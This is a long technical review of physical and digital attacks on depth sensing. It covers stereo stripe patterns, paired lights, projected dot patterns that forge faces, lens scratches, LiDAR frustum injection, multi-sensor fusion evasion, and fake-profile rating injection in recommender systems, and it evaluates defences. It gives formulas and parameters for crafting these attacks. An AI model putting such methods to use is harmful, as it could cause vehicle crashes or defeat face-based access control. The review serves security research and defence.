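To spoof a LiDAR with laser light, an attacker has to control arrival times to within nanoseconds or less. Stereo and structured-light cameras calculate distance from where things appear in an image, not from timing, so a printed pattern or a projector can be enough to change the measured distance. Time-of-flight cameras work more like a LiDAR. In all three types of camera, a pixel's position fixes the direction of its point, so a false reading moves the point only along that line of sight. The attacker can therefore set at most the distance at each pixel, and most of the attacks below give much less control.

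### A match that is one stripe off

To match its two images, a stereo camera's software takes a small block of pixels at position x in one of them, tries a range of disparities d and keeps the one with the lowest matching cost C, which measures how different the two blocks look. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, several disparities fit about equally well. Xing, Cao and colleagues express this in *DepthVanish* (2025) as

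C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

for any whole number n. Take a camera with a focal length of f = 700 pixels and a baseline of B = 0.12 m. An object 10 m away has a disparity of 700 × 0.12 / 10 = 8.4 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software can settle on any of these values:

| Match | Disparity (pixels) | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods too low | 0.4 | 210 m |
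| One period too low | 4.4 | 19 m |
| Correct | 8.4 | 10 m |
| One period too high | 12.4 | 6.8 m |
| Two periods too high | 16.4 | 5.1 m |

A mistake of one stripe can add 9 m to the estimated distance but remove only about 3 m, because distance varies inversely with disparity.

The attacker chooses the width of the stripes on the object, not in the image. On a flat surface that faces the camera at distance Z, stripes that repeat every w metres appear f·w/Z pixels apart. Putting this into the stereo formula gives

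Z_false = Z·B / (B + n·w)

The 4-pixel stripes in the example are 5.7 cm apart on the object. One stripe too many gives 68% of the true distance, and one too few gives 191%, however far away the object is. The attacker can adjust the false distance quite finely by changing the spacing. But the change applies to a whole region, because a block of pixels has several good matches only if the pattern around it repeats.

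### Patterns that move a real obstacle

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) use simple repeating patterns of this kind to control the distance that stereo cameras report for real obstacles. They trace the weakness to the cameras' pixel sampling and calibration. When several matches are almost equally good, small sampling or calibration errors may determine which one the camera uses.

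The attack needs no adversarial machine learning. The team tested it on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a method that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. Making an obstacle appear farther away could be more dangerous, because the self-driving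 vehicle might brake too late, but the reported driving test covers only obstacles that appear closer.

The pattern can cause this error even when it fills only part of the scene, and regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause it without an attacker. This makes the attack unusually realistic by most standards for a legitimate perturbation. It is cheap and physically realisable, and people would have little reason to find a striped surface suspicious.

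Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one based on the similarity scores the software already calculates when it compares blocks. Several nearly equal scores at regular intervals would suggest a repeating pattern. For conventional algorithms, the software then avoids choosing a wrong match, and for neural networks the team modified the models themselves. If such a defence only discarded doubtful readings, an attacker could still use stripes to create gaps in the depth map, so its usefulness depends largely on how often it recovers the true distance.

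A repeated texture does not always cause an error. When Xing and colleagues put a simple repeated texture on a patch 7 m away, the predicted distance was 7.1 m. Earlier attacks had spread repeating noise over the whole image, which is possible only by editing the image data. *DepthVanish* makes a patch effective by optimising regular gaps between the repeated textures. The results may differ from those in *Illusion of Depth* because of the choice of pattern, since the software can still select the correct match when several fit equally well.

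Other attacks use more than repetition. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an attack that searches combinations of nine visual properties, including brightness, blur and block repetition, instead of adjusting each pixel of a patch. It looks for patterns that break assumptions shared by many stereo methods, such as that a spot looks the same to both cameras. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) cover a whole vehicle with an optimised texture that makes the vehicle blend into the background in the depth map. They render the texture separately for each camera position so that it works from different viewpoints. Both attacks use a surface designed in detail to give a whole region a false distance.

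### Two lights mistaken for one

Striped surfaces can only change the distance of something that is already there. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, created obstacles in empty air by shining two bright lights at a stereo camera. One light looks brighter to the left camera and the other to the right. The software matches the two brightest spots as if they were a single object. If the beams cross and the lights are a distance D apart, the false obstacle appears at

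Z_false = Z·B / (B + D)

This is the stripe formula for n = 1, with the distance between the lights in place of the stripe spacing. If the lights are 1 m apart and 4 m from a camera with a 12 cm baseline, the obstacle appears 43 cm away.

The attack also uses lens flare. Some of the light reflects inside the lens and forms a faint green orb on the opposite side of the image centre from the light. The software can match the orb in one image with the orb in the other, which also creates a false obstacle. At night, this worked even with both lights outside the camera's field of view.

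The main target was a commercial drone that brakes for obstacles less than 6 m away. Zhou and colleagues produced false distances from 0.5 to 16 m. In the dark, they could fake an obstacle within the 6 m braking range from up to 13 m away. In daylight of 4,000 lux, the attack worked from up to 8 m. Direct sunlight is far brighter, at more than 30,000 lux, and the team acknowledges that stronger light can defeat the attack because the camera shortens its exposure and the background becomes clearer.

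In the measurements, the attacker also had little control over the exact distance. With crossed beams from 5 m away, the formula gives 0.54 m, but the drone reported 0.5 m at night and 0.5 to 2 m by day. When both lights covered both cameras, the reading at night ranged from 0.5 to 16 m. Uncrossed beams should have produced an obstacle about 1 m away through lens flare, but from 4 m or more away at night, the drone reported at least 10.5 m. Zhou and colleagues say that most results match their formulas, though the match is better for the crossed beams. They acknowledge that they cannot adjust single pixels and have only coarse control over distance.

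Coarse control was enough to affect a flying drone. The attack stopped it in mid-air from 7 m away while the pilot was still pushing the control forward. In another test, the attack made the drone drift off its path while it was following a person. The drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground, and the team notes that a faster or higher drone would be harder to hit. The attack still worked in rain, snow and wind.

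The attack also worked on a RealSense camera that combines stereo with a projected infrared pattern. The false obstacle remained in every test, probably because the bright light washed out the pattern. Zhou and colleagues expect that combining stereo with a separate LiDAR could stop the attack. The RealSense tests provide little evidence either way, because the camera's two methods share the same lenses and fail under the same light.

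Both stereo attacks exploit false matches, but *DoubleStar* also overexposes the pixels around each light, which software could look for, whereas a checkerboard on a car can have ordinary brightness. The lights also have to follow a moving camera, while a printed pattern works without anyone present. Zhou and colleagues add that defences designed for traditional adversarial examples are poorly suited to *DoubleStar* because they assume constraints on the perturbation that bright lights do not satisfy.

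### Forging a face with projected dots

Structured light gives an attacker much finer control. The camera compares the dots it has projected with a stored image of the same pattern on a flat surface at distance Z_ref. A dot that lands on something at distance Z appears shifted by

Δx = f·B·(1/Z_ref − 1/Z)

Most of these cameras always project the same dot pattern. An attacker can therefore prepare a copy with the dots shifted and project it onto a flat surface, and the camera will calculate an uneven surface.

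The attacker needs only modest precision. For a camera with focal length f = 600 pixels and baseline B = 7.5 cm, shifting a dot by one pixel at a range of 50 cm changes its calculated distance by about 6 mm. A LiDAR spoofer would have to control its timing to about 0.04 nanoseconds to make the same change. The pattern contains tens of thousands of dots, so the attacker has close to one adjustable value per point.

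In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used this method against face-recognition systems that check depth to reject printed photographs. A neural network estimated the shape of a person's face from a single photo, and an infrared projector 50 cm from a print of the photo added that shape to it. The team tested 50 faces against three commercial systems, with 1,000 frames per face. The false depth passed 79.4% of the time.

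Some systems also check the colour image for signs of a printed photo. To pass both checks, Wu and colleagues added small white squares to the print. They chose the squares by repeatedly querying the system for its confidence score. The paper gives the overall success rate as 59.4% in one place and 57.4% in another. The 57.4% figure agrees with the average rates it reports for the separate systems, which are 55.5%, 48% and 68.5%.

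Room lighting made little difference to the false depth because the camera measures depth with infrared light. Between 50 and 400 lux, a range typical of indoor lighting, the false depth passed at least 70% of the time. The projector's position mattered more, and the success rate fell to 30% when the projector was more than 6 cm to one side of the camera.

The attack also worked in 61% of frames on a commercial access-control device of a type used at airports and banks. The researchers first had to cover the device's own dot projector. A person at an unattended door might have time to do that, but nobody could do it to a moving vehicle. These percentages are shares of frames, not of attempts to get through a door. A device that accepts any single good frame would be fooled in a higher share of attempts, and one that requires a long unbroken run of good frames would be fooled in a lower share.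 Wu and colleagues recommend changing the dot pattern at random, which would force an attacker to read each new pattern and recalculate the false one in time.

### A per-point attack made of light

*DepthFake* copies the shape of a real face, so its false depth data looks much like a correct measurement of a real person. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the digital attacks on point clouds. Its method optimises small changes to a face's points until a network recognises the wrong person, then produces those changes with light.

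The camera projects stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. It measures each pixel's position in the stripe cycle, called the phase, and uses it to calculate distance. A small change in the projected brightness shifts the measured phase and so changes the calculated distance. An attacker can alter the camera's own stripes or use a second projector to add light to the face. The second method is more realistic because an outsider rarely controls the camera's projector.

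Li and colleagues allowed each point to move only towards or away from the camera, the same restriction that an attacker who delays LiDAR echoes faces. In simulation, the altered faces still fooled five networks 93% to 99% of the time when any wrong identity counted as a success. The optimiser can evidently find effective changes along the line of sight if it searches for them from the start.

In physical tests on ten people at a distance of about 1.5 m, 90% of attacks made the network give a wrong identity, and 40% made it give the identity the attacker had chosen. The rates were the same for both versions of the attack. These results are strong evidence that per-point perturbations can be physically realised, at least with a structured-light camera at close range. They also show that the objection to sideways movement is not decisive by itself.

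The conditions still favoured the attacker. Li and colleagues built the camera system themselves and attacked recognition networks that they had trained and knew completely. When they tested the altered faces on a different network from the one used to optimise them, the success rate fell to between 17% and 54%. The person also stayed in front of the projector. Li and colleagues allowed for small head movements by optimising over random shifts and rotations, but a car passing a roadside projector would move much more. On a LiDAR, the 10 cm error on each point would hide such small changes.

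### Time-of-flight cameras and redirected light

A continuous-wave time-of-flight camera measures how far the returning light lags behind the light it emitted. If an attacker adds light with the same modulation frequency, each pixel receives the sum of two waves. Suppose the frequency is 20 MHz, the true distance is 2 m, and the attacker's light arrives with the lag that an object at 4 m would produce. If the two waves are equally strong, the camera calculates 3 m, and if the attacker's wave is twice as strong, it calculates about 3.4 m.

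A single lamp gives every pixel a wave with nearly the same lag, so it would shift all the measured distances towards one value. The shift would be largest for dark or distant surfaces, which return less light. To control the distance at each pixel separately, the attacker would have to send each one differently timed light. The attacker would also have to match the camera's frequency closely, or the false distance would drift. These limits follow from how the camera measures distance, and an experiment might reveal others.

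Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, in *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, avoid the timing problem by redirecting the camera's own light. They attack software that detects deepfakes filmed from a screen. The software estimates depth from the colour image and compares it with the depth sensor's measurement. The two normally differ when the camera films a screen, because the screen is flat. The attack uses a hot mirror, which lets visible light through but reflects infrared. The colour camera records a face on a monitor behind the mirror, while the depth sensor measures a cardboard figure or mannequin off to one side.

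With a video of a talking person, the attack passed the check in all 318 frames, or about ten seconds. The attacker can give each part of the image a different distance, but only by physically building the figure in that shape. The false depth contains no timing errors, because the sensor correctly measures the distance its light has travelled. The attack needs a mirror in front of both sensors, which suits someone forging a video with their own camera better than someone attacking a passing robot.

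An attacker who can change the depth map after the measurement needs no mirror or projector. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) considers a device that proves its location by sending a place's visual features and their 3D positions. The attacker replaces the sensor's depth map with one that an AI model has generated from the colour image, before the device calculates the positions. This digital attack requires write access and gives the attacker control over every pixel's distance. However, distance is the only number the attacker changes for each pixel, because the features' positions in the image stay the same.

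### Scratches that look like wear

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance from a single ordinary camera. One image does not determine distance, so a neural network infers it from cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLASH, an attack that disturbs these cues by scratching the lens or its protective cover.

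The attacker needs access to the camera only once, for example while the car is parked, and the scratch then stays in place, like altered LiDAR calibration. But it has little effect until a small, bright light shines on it, such as another car's headlights or sunlight reflecting off that car's bodywork. The scratch scatters this light into a streak across the image. The streak tends to follow the other car, because the light comes from there, and looks like flare from a dirty or worn lens.

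The attacker cannot draw an arbitrary streak. He and colleagues describe each scratch as a straight line with two numbers:

x·cos α + y·sin α = b

The angle α sets the scratch's direction, and b sets its distance from the centre of the cover. The streak forms at the point on the scratch's line closest to the light's position in the image, and the camera's focus determines the streak's length. With two scratches, the attacker chooses four numbers, and the scene determines everything else. The streaks shift the estimated distance of one region, usually the vehicle with the lights.

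The team simulated scratches on 892 frames from nuScenes and tested three depth-estimation networks. The largest reported shifts made vehicles appear 32% closer or 36% farther away, so a car at 20 m could seem to be at 13.6 or 27.2 m. The team optimised each pair of scratches for a short sequence showing one vehicle. The scratches kept their effect on other vehicles and scenes seen from a similar angle, but an attacker has to predict roughly where in the image the target will appear and know the type of network and the approximate camera settings.

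An attacker with access to a camera has a plausible reason to scratch it rather than simply cover it. A covered camera fails at once, and the vehicle or its owner would probably notice. A scratch can pass an inspection and take effect weeks later.

He and colleagues also engraved real covers, in acrylic and in glass, and filmed a white SUV beside a parking lot. They had no independent measurement of its distance, so they compared the scratched camera's estimates with those of a clean camera mounted beside it. The scratches caused depth errors well above the normal fluctuation in the clean camera's estimates, both when the SUV was parked and when it drove towards the cameras, which stayed on a tripod.

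## Whether a fooled sensor misleads the vehicle

A scratched lens or a well-aimed laser can put a false distance into a vehicle's data, but the error makes the vehicle brake or crash only if it gets through the rest of the driving software. That software compares readings from different sensors, links detections over time and ignores objects outside the vehicle's path. Some of these steps remove errors and others make them worse.

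### From a detection to the brakes

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from 121 papers and traced how attacks on sensors affect the vehicle. For each attack, two experts drew a graph of the errors it causes and noted what each step requires. They rated errors mainly by how precisely the attacker controls them, whether they last from frame to frame, and how close to the vehicle they appear. The graphs are expert judgements and contain no measured probabilities.

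In one example, an attacker uses a laser to create a false car ahead of the vehicle. The planner brakes at once for a car directly in front, but a false object within 5 m of a modern sensor is hard to produce because the attacker must imitate the dense cluster of points that a real object would return at that distance. A false car farther away can still cause braking if the tracker links its detections into a path and the prediction software extends that path across the vehicle's own. The planner may then brake hard even though the false car never came close. This requires the false car to move plausibly over many frames.

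Hiding an object often takes more persistence than creating one. Suppose the software remembers an object once it has detected it, and an attack works on each frame independently with probability p. Over n frames,

chance of hiding the object throughout = pⁿ

chance of creating a false one at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 95% chance of hiding an object in any one frame has only a 36% chance of hiding it in all 20 frames of a sequence, while an attack with a 10% chance per frame of creating a false object has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 frames.

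Commercial traffic-sign recognition systems keep a memory of signs they have already detected. Researchers tested academic attacks on commercial systems and reported at the NDSS security conference in 2025 that the attacks often failed to generalise. They traced much of the failure to this memory. An attacker therefore has to prevent such a system from detecting a stop sign from the moment the car could first read it.

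Trackers for moving traffic discard an object's history sooner, and an attacker can exploit that. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" in recorded data. After half a second, the tracker had dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The detector still detected the car, but the system no longer predicted its path. This was a single demonstration, and the team edited the labels directly.

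Ordinary engineering choices can also stop an error from misleading the vehicle. Earlier prediction attacks exploited a neural network that the Apollo driving system uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths each object's path and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that the software expects the car to pull out. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for a stationary car, so this attack would fail against it.

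### The frustum attack

Comparing sensors should remove a false car that appears in only one of them. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested this in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* by copying up to 200 LiDAR points from half-hidden real cars into the scan, without regard to the camera image. Against three of four camera-LiDAR detectors, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

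They then found a way around the camera. A single camera measures direction but not distance. With focal length f, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at

u = f·X/Z, v = f·Y/Z

Multiplying a point's X, Y and Z by the same positive number doesn't change its image coordinates. The box that software draws around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid in space, called a frustum, which starts at the camera and widens through the car and beyond it. False LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum line up with the image of the real car. The attacker only needs to know roughly where that car is, and can move the points along the frustum by changing the laser's delay.

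In the main test, the team took every car that a detector had found in the KITTI validation scans and added between 2 and 200 points, at distances from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. They ran more than 75 million combinations on seven detectors. They could use nearly every car 15 to 40 m away to create a false object on every detector. The smallest number of points that worked averaged under 20 for almost all detectors. In one example, 20 points placed 7 m behind a car made the software report a car there and miss the real one, which had 238 points. At 35 m, points added at a well-chosen distance could hide half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

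In these rates, a car counts as vulnerable if any of the combinations worked. A roadside attacker can't see the detector's output and has to choose one combination in advance, so their success rate may be lower.

The attack tolerates an inaccurate laser. A random blob of points worked about as well as the copied outline of a car. The blob's scatter along the beam had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the same as the error Sato and colleagues later measured for false points on a Velodyne VLP-16. Random firing times on newer sensors would scatter the points much farther, but only along their rays, so they would stay inside the frustum. They might no longer form a cluster, and Hallyburton and colleagues did not test scatter that wide.

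Existing defences mostly failed because they look for physical contradictions that the frustum attack avoids. CARLO, for example, rejects a detected car if many laser rays pass through it. Few rays pass through a fake car placed behind a real one, because the real car blocks them. More than 92% of the attacks still succeeded against every detector with CARLO in place. An attacker can also make CARLO reject a real car by placing false points behind it, so that rays seem to pass through the car. With up to 200 points, this made CARLO discard more than 40% of cars 50 m away. Another defence, Shadow-Catcher, examines the empty region behind each object. Hallyburton and colleagues' version caught more of the attacks but also rejected 64% to 97% of the real cars that the four fusion detectors had found.

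A tracker makes a further check. It predicts where each object should be next and calculates

g = zᵀ·S⁻¹·z

Here z is the difference between the predicted and the measured position, and S describes how large a difference the tracker expects. If g exceeds a threshold, the tracker ignores the measurement. A false car that jumps several metres fails this test, but one that moves gradually can pass.

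Hallyburton and colleagues tested this on recorded scenes, with 60 to 65 false points per frame and five frames a second. At an intersection, they made a waiting car appear to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of ten false positions in two seconds, and the resulting path led to a collision about a second later. In a motorway scene, they took a car that the tracker was already following closely and moved its apparent position away over five frames. The tracker then estimated that the car was speeding up. Adaptive cruise control would probably accelerate towards the real car, but the team did not test this.

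The researchers tested the eighth perception system, Apollo's, in a driving simulator. They could not alter the simulated sensor data during a drive, so they recorded a drive, added the false points afterwards, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in the simulator. The car made an emergency stop in its lane. They could not test whether a false object behind a real car would make Apollo swerve, because Apollo could hardly perform any evasive manoeuvre, even with perfect data about a car driving straight at it.

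Outdoors, they used a laser to place points at chosen distances behind a real car and to move them smoothly. The sensor was a VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine sensors, and this was the only one on which an attacker could freely choose a pattern. The sensor and laser stood still, although the car between them moved in some trials, and no vehicle drove itself.

### Objects that fool several sensors

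An attacker can also fool every sensor at the same time. A 3D-printed object designed in 2021 hides from both a camera and a LiDAR, so that a vehicle drives into it. It fooled representative fusion systems more than 90% of the time, and in simulation an industry-grade driving system hit it in every run. Its designers also scanned printed versions with real cameras and LiDARs. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that designing such a shape requires full access to the perception models or close copies of them.

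In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) also attacked radar, and used an object to hide a car rather than the object itself. The object is a piece of cardboard with metal foil and a coloured patch. The patch disturbs the camera's neural network, the cardboard blocks some LiDAR points and creates others, and the foil reflects radar waves away from the receiver.

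The foil does not have to cover the whole car, because it only has to weaken the car's echo until the radar ignores it. A radar ignores echoes below a threshold that it sets according to the background noise, since a very low threshold would cause constant false alarms from trees, buildings and lamp posts. An attack with foil also does not need the sub-nanosecond synchronisation that some earlier radar attacks needed.

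Before the attack, Zhu and colleagues calculate the objects' number, size, colours, positions and angles, trying to keep them few and small. On a real autonomous-vehicle testbed, two objects continuously hid a target vehicle from a system that fused camera, LiDAR and radar data. Tests with Apollo indicated that this could lead to a collision.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the fusion system. Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that some companies publish their software and that anyone can buy a car and take it apart. The attacker may also choose the road, the weather and the target car. The objects could hang from drones that hover for a few seconds and then leave. Zhu and colleagues call this highly stealthy, which is fair for the vehicle's software. But other road users would probably notice two drones carrying foil-covered boards in front of a car.

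An attack on the camera alone can degrade detection in a system that fuses camera and LiDAR data. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, covers seven attacks on fusion systems, including one that targets only the camera. That attack used patches to cut one fusion model's average precision from 0.824 to 0.353, although the LiDAR data were intact. A network that merges features from both sensors learns how much weight to give each, and may rely on a fooled camera. Finkenzeller and colleagues saw a similar effect when delayed camera images made two detectors lose most of their detections. However, average precision measures the detector's output and does not show how a vehicle would respond.

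### The camera-LiDAR phantom

The boards and the printed object work by reflection alone. *Cross-Modal Phantom* proposes using two active devices to create a false object in empty space. An infrared projector would draw a pedestrian or car on the road surface for the camera, and a laser or radio transmitter would add matching points to the LiDAR scan.

The researchers pasted pictures into 400 KITTI images and added points to the matching scans, 20 to 40 m ahead of the car, without building either device. The software detected 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians, the latter just above the 0.5 threshold for success.

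It is unclear how much the pictures contributed. The final detector was PointPillars, which normally uses only LiDAR points. The paper describes attaching image features to each point, but reports no comparison with an unaltered camera image. Sun and colleagues had already fooled LiDAR-only detectors more than 80% of the time with added points. To show that agreement between the sensors caused the result, the researchers would need to add the same points without the pictures and see the success rate fall. Hallyburton and colleagues saw such a fall when they attacked fusion detectors without regard to the camera.

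The attack would also be physically difficult. Automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector would need far more power than the image-editing test suggests. Khan and colleagues, whose review includes a similar simulation, say the two false signals must match within 10 to 50 milliseconds. They acknowledge that their simulation places every LiDAR point perfectly. The attacker also has to estimate the vehicle's extrinsic calibration. At 30 m, an error of 1° would put the points half a metre to one side of the picture, about the width of a pedestrian.

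### Simulated attacks and measured lasers

*ATLAS* simulates LiDAR attacks on a much larger scale, with more than 460,000 scans based on 195 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset. Each drive alternates between stretches with and without an attack. In the injection tests, a false car of 100 to 1,000 points appears 15 to 20 m ahead for about three seconds at a time. The removal tests delete points from a sector 10° to 60° wide around a real car. The table shows five of the nine detectors. The injection column gives results for the hardest setting, 500 to 1,000 points that stay at a fixed place on the road.

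| Detector | Score without attack | Reports the false car | Misses the real car (20° sector, all points removed) | Misses the real car (60° sector, 90% removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF, 8 frames | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

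Detectors that score better on ordinary data tend to cope better with missing points but accept false cars more readily. *ATLAS* suggests that a common training method is responsible. To give a detector more examples, developers paste cars from one scan into another, often in places where a real sensor could not have seen them. The detector may learn to accept pasted cars, and spoofed cars look much like them. The evidence for this is indirect. Adding a memory of the scene to PHiM improved its resistance to removal but made it slightly worse against most injections, which the researchers took as a sign that memory was not the cause. They did not report results for a detector trained without pasted cars.

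LoGoNet, the only detector that used a camera, accepted the false car more often than two LiDAR-only detectors did. By contrast, most fusion detectors in Hallyburton and colleagues' test rejected nearly all false cars that the camera did not support. The two tests used different data and fusion methods, so how much a camera protects a system seems to depend heavily on how the system combines it with the LiDAR.

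Using earlier scans gave little protection either. For a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans, removing points from the latest scan alone raised the miss rate from zero to about 47%, and removing them from all four raised it to about 90%. The rate fell to about 15% once the newest scan was clean again, even though the other three were still missing points. An attack therefore takes effect quickly, but the attacker has to keep it up.

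The assumed injections go beyond what researchers have shown even on the easily spoofed VLP-16. Seen from the side at 15 m, a car 4.5 m long and 1.5 m high spans about three of the sensor's rows with 86 measurements in each, or roughly 260 points. No laser could make that sensor report 500 to 1,000 points on such a car. The setting with 100 to 200 points fits the VLP-16 much better. The Waymo scans have 64 rows and can hold more points, but Sato and colleagues did not test Waymo's sensors. *ATLAS* also replays recorded points without the 10 cm error within a frame or the 35 cm movement between frames that Sato and colleagues measured.

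The simulation is also too strict because it discards every false point behind a real surface. Most driving LiDARs keep the strongest echo, which can be a false pulse that arrives after the real one, so the simulation leaves out some of the points that a frustum attack behind a car could use.

The removal tests have a firmer basis, because *ATLAS* takes its removal rates from the roadside study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. But its 90% rate for a 60° sector is far above the 38% they measured on the Hesai XT32, so it cannot represent every sensor. *ATLAS* also uses their road results to decide how often the simulated laser fires, then counts only the frames in which it fired. A miss rate of 100% therefore means that the detector missed the car in all of those frames, which gives little indication of how often a roadside attacker would succeed. *ATLAS* acknowledges that its results have not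 been checked against attack hardware.

### False positions and the inertial check

A vehicle can detect every car correctly and still have the wrong estimate of its own position. Zhang and colleagues shifted a vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded data, and in one scene the prediction software wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

The moving false walls in *D-SLAMSpoof* cause much larger errors, of 3 m or more. The localisation software rejects a wall that moves too far between scans, so a wall causes the largest error when it moves just under that limit. With a limit of 1 m and ten scans a second, the most damaging speed should be about 10 m/s. In simulation, the error was largest at 9.8 m/s with this limit and at 4.9 m/s with a limit of 0.5 m.

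Two of the three localisation programs in the test already combined the LiDAR with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation and does not depend on light. This did not protect them. The researchers' own defence, ISD-SLAM, keeps the inertial estimate separate and compares it with the LiDAR's:

D = w₁·E_direction + w₂·E_speed

The two errors measure how much the estimates differ on the vehicle's direction and speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. When D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the LiDAR estimate and relies on its inertial sensors. After the attack, it restarts the LiDAR localisation and joins the new path to the old one.

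On two simulated courses, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the errors caused by the attack. It also prevented the sudden jumps in position. The researchers had chosen the weights and threshold on a different course, and they acknowledge that finding good values is hard when the route is unknown.

An attacker might avoid the alarm by moving the wall slowly. The position error would also grow more slowly, but even an error of about 0.3 m may take a vehicle out of its lane. The reported tests use fast-moving walls, so they do not establish how small an error the check can detect. Inertial estimates also drift, which would limit how long a vehicle could safely rely on them. The attack depends on knowing the LiDAR's scan pattern, and *D-SLAMSpoof* acknowledges that random firing times or pulse fingerprints may weaken it. No vehicle steered by the false position in any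 of these tests.

### How often researchers test whole vehicles

Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion. In Khan and colleagues' review, 15 of 48 studies included real-world tests. A real-world test may involve only a sensor and a detector, so fewer than 15 may have tested a vehicle while it drove itself, and neither review gives that number. The roadside laser study and the malicious firmware study both tested vehicles that were driving themselves, but the laser tests took place at 15 km/h or less and the firmware study demonstrated each effect only once.

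Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to cost, since such tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Driving simulators are cheaper but do not model laser pulses or how a sensor processes them. Sixteen of the 48 papers recommend defences that use several sensors, often without testing them against the attack in question. Zhang and colleagues also leave out vehicles in which one learned model does most of the driving, so their account of where errors stop propagating may not apply to such designs.

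Crash totals are weak evidence of whether anyone has used these attacks outside research. *Cross-Modal Phantom* cites 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes that US regulators recorded between July 2021 and May 2024, but doesn't break them down by cause. To recognise a laser attack, investigators would need the LiDAR recording from just before the crash. High-frequency removal would leave scattered points in that recording, but a well-placed false car could look like an ordinary detection error.

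## Fake users and fake reviews

Attacks outside research are much better documented for recommender systems, the software that shops and streaming services use to suggest products, films or places. These systems rely on the website's record of what people buy, rate and click. As with point clouds, researchers who attack this data have to ask which parts of it an outsider could really change.

### Editing rows and adding rows

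Many recommenders work from a matrix of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the recommender predicts the missing ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) uses film data with about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, which fill about 4% of the cells.

An attacker can try to edit existing users' data or add invented users. Editing requires write access to the site's data or control of other people's accounts, while adding invented users, known as fake-profile injection, requires only new accounts. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) calls injection the more practical scenario and leaves account hacking to other security research.

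Suppose an item has 100 ratings that average 3.8 stars, or 380 stars in total. Twenty false five-star ratings lift the average to

(380 + 20·5) / (100 + 20) = 4.0

In general, lifting n ratings from an average of m to a target t takes

k = n·(t − m) / (5 − t)

false five-star ratings. An item with 10,000 ratings would need 2,000 of them for the same lift, and taking the first item to 4.5 instead of 4.0 would need 140. Someone with write access has an easier job. Changing five one-star ratings to five stars also brings the average to 4.0, and so does deleting seven one-star ratings.

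The attacker can put any permitted rating in any cell of the new rows, which is as much freedom as a digital attack has over a point cloud, but cannot change anyone else's row. The question is then how much a few new rows can change the predictions for real users.

### Profiles made by hand

Lam and Riedl tested two simple kinds of fake user on a stored copy of the film ratings. Both gave five stars to the films they were promoting. For every other film, a "RandomBot" drew a random rating around the overall average of 3.6, while an "AverageBot" drew one around that film's average. Film sites publish these averages, so the attacker did not need to see individual users' ratings.

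They attacked two common methods. The *user-user* method looks for the 20 people most similar to user u who have rated film i, and predicts

p = r̄_u + Σ w_v·(r_vi − r̄_v) / Σ w_v

where r̄_u is the user's own average rating, r_vi is neighbour v's rating of the film, r̄_v is that neighbour's average and w_v is the similarity between the two people. Take a user whose average is 3.5. If all 20 neighbours are fake users who average 3.6 and gave the film five stars, the prediction is 3.5 + 1.4 = 4.9. If half of them are fake, and the real ones found the film no better than average, it is 4.2 (with equal weights).

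The *item-item* method averages the user's own ratings of the 20 most similar films, weighted by similarity. Fake users can change which films count as similar but not the ratings the real user gave, so the prediction cannot exceed that user's highest rating among those films.

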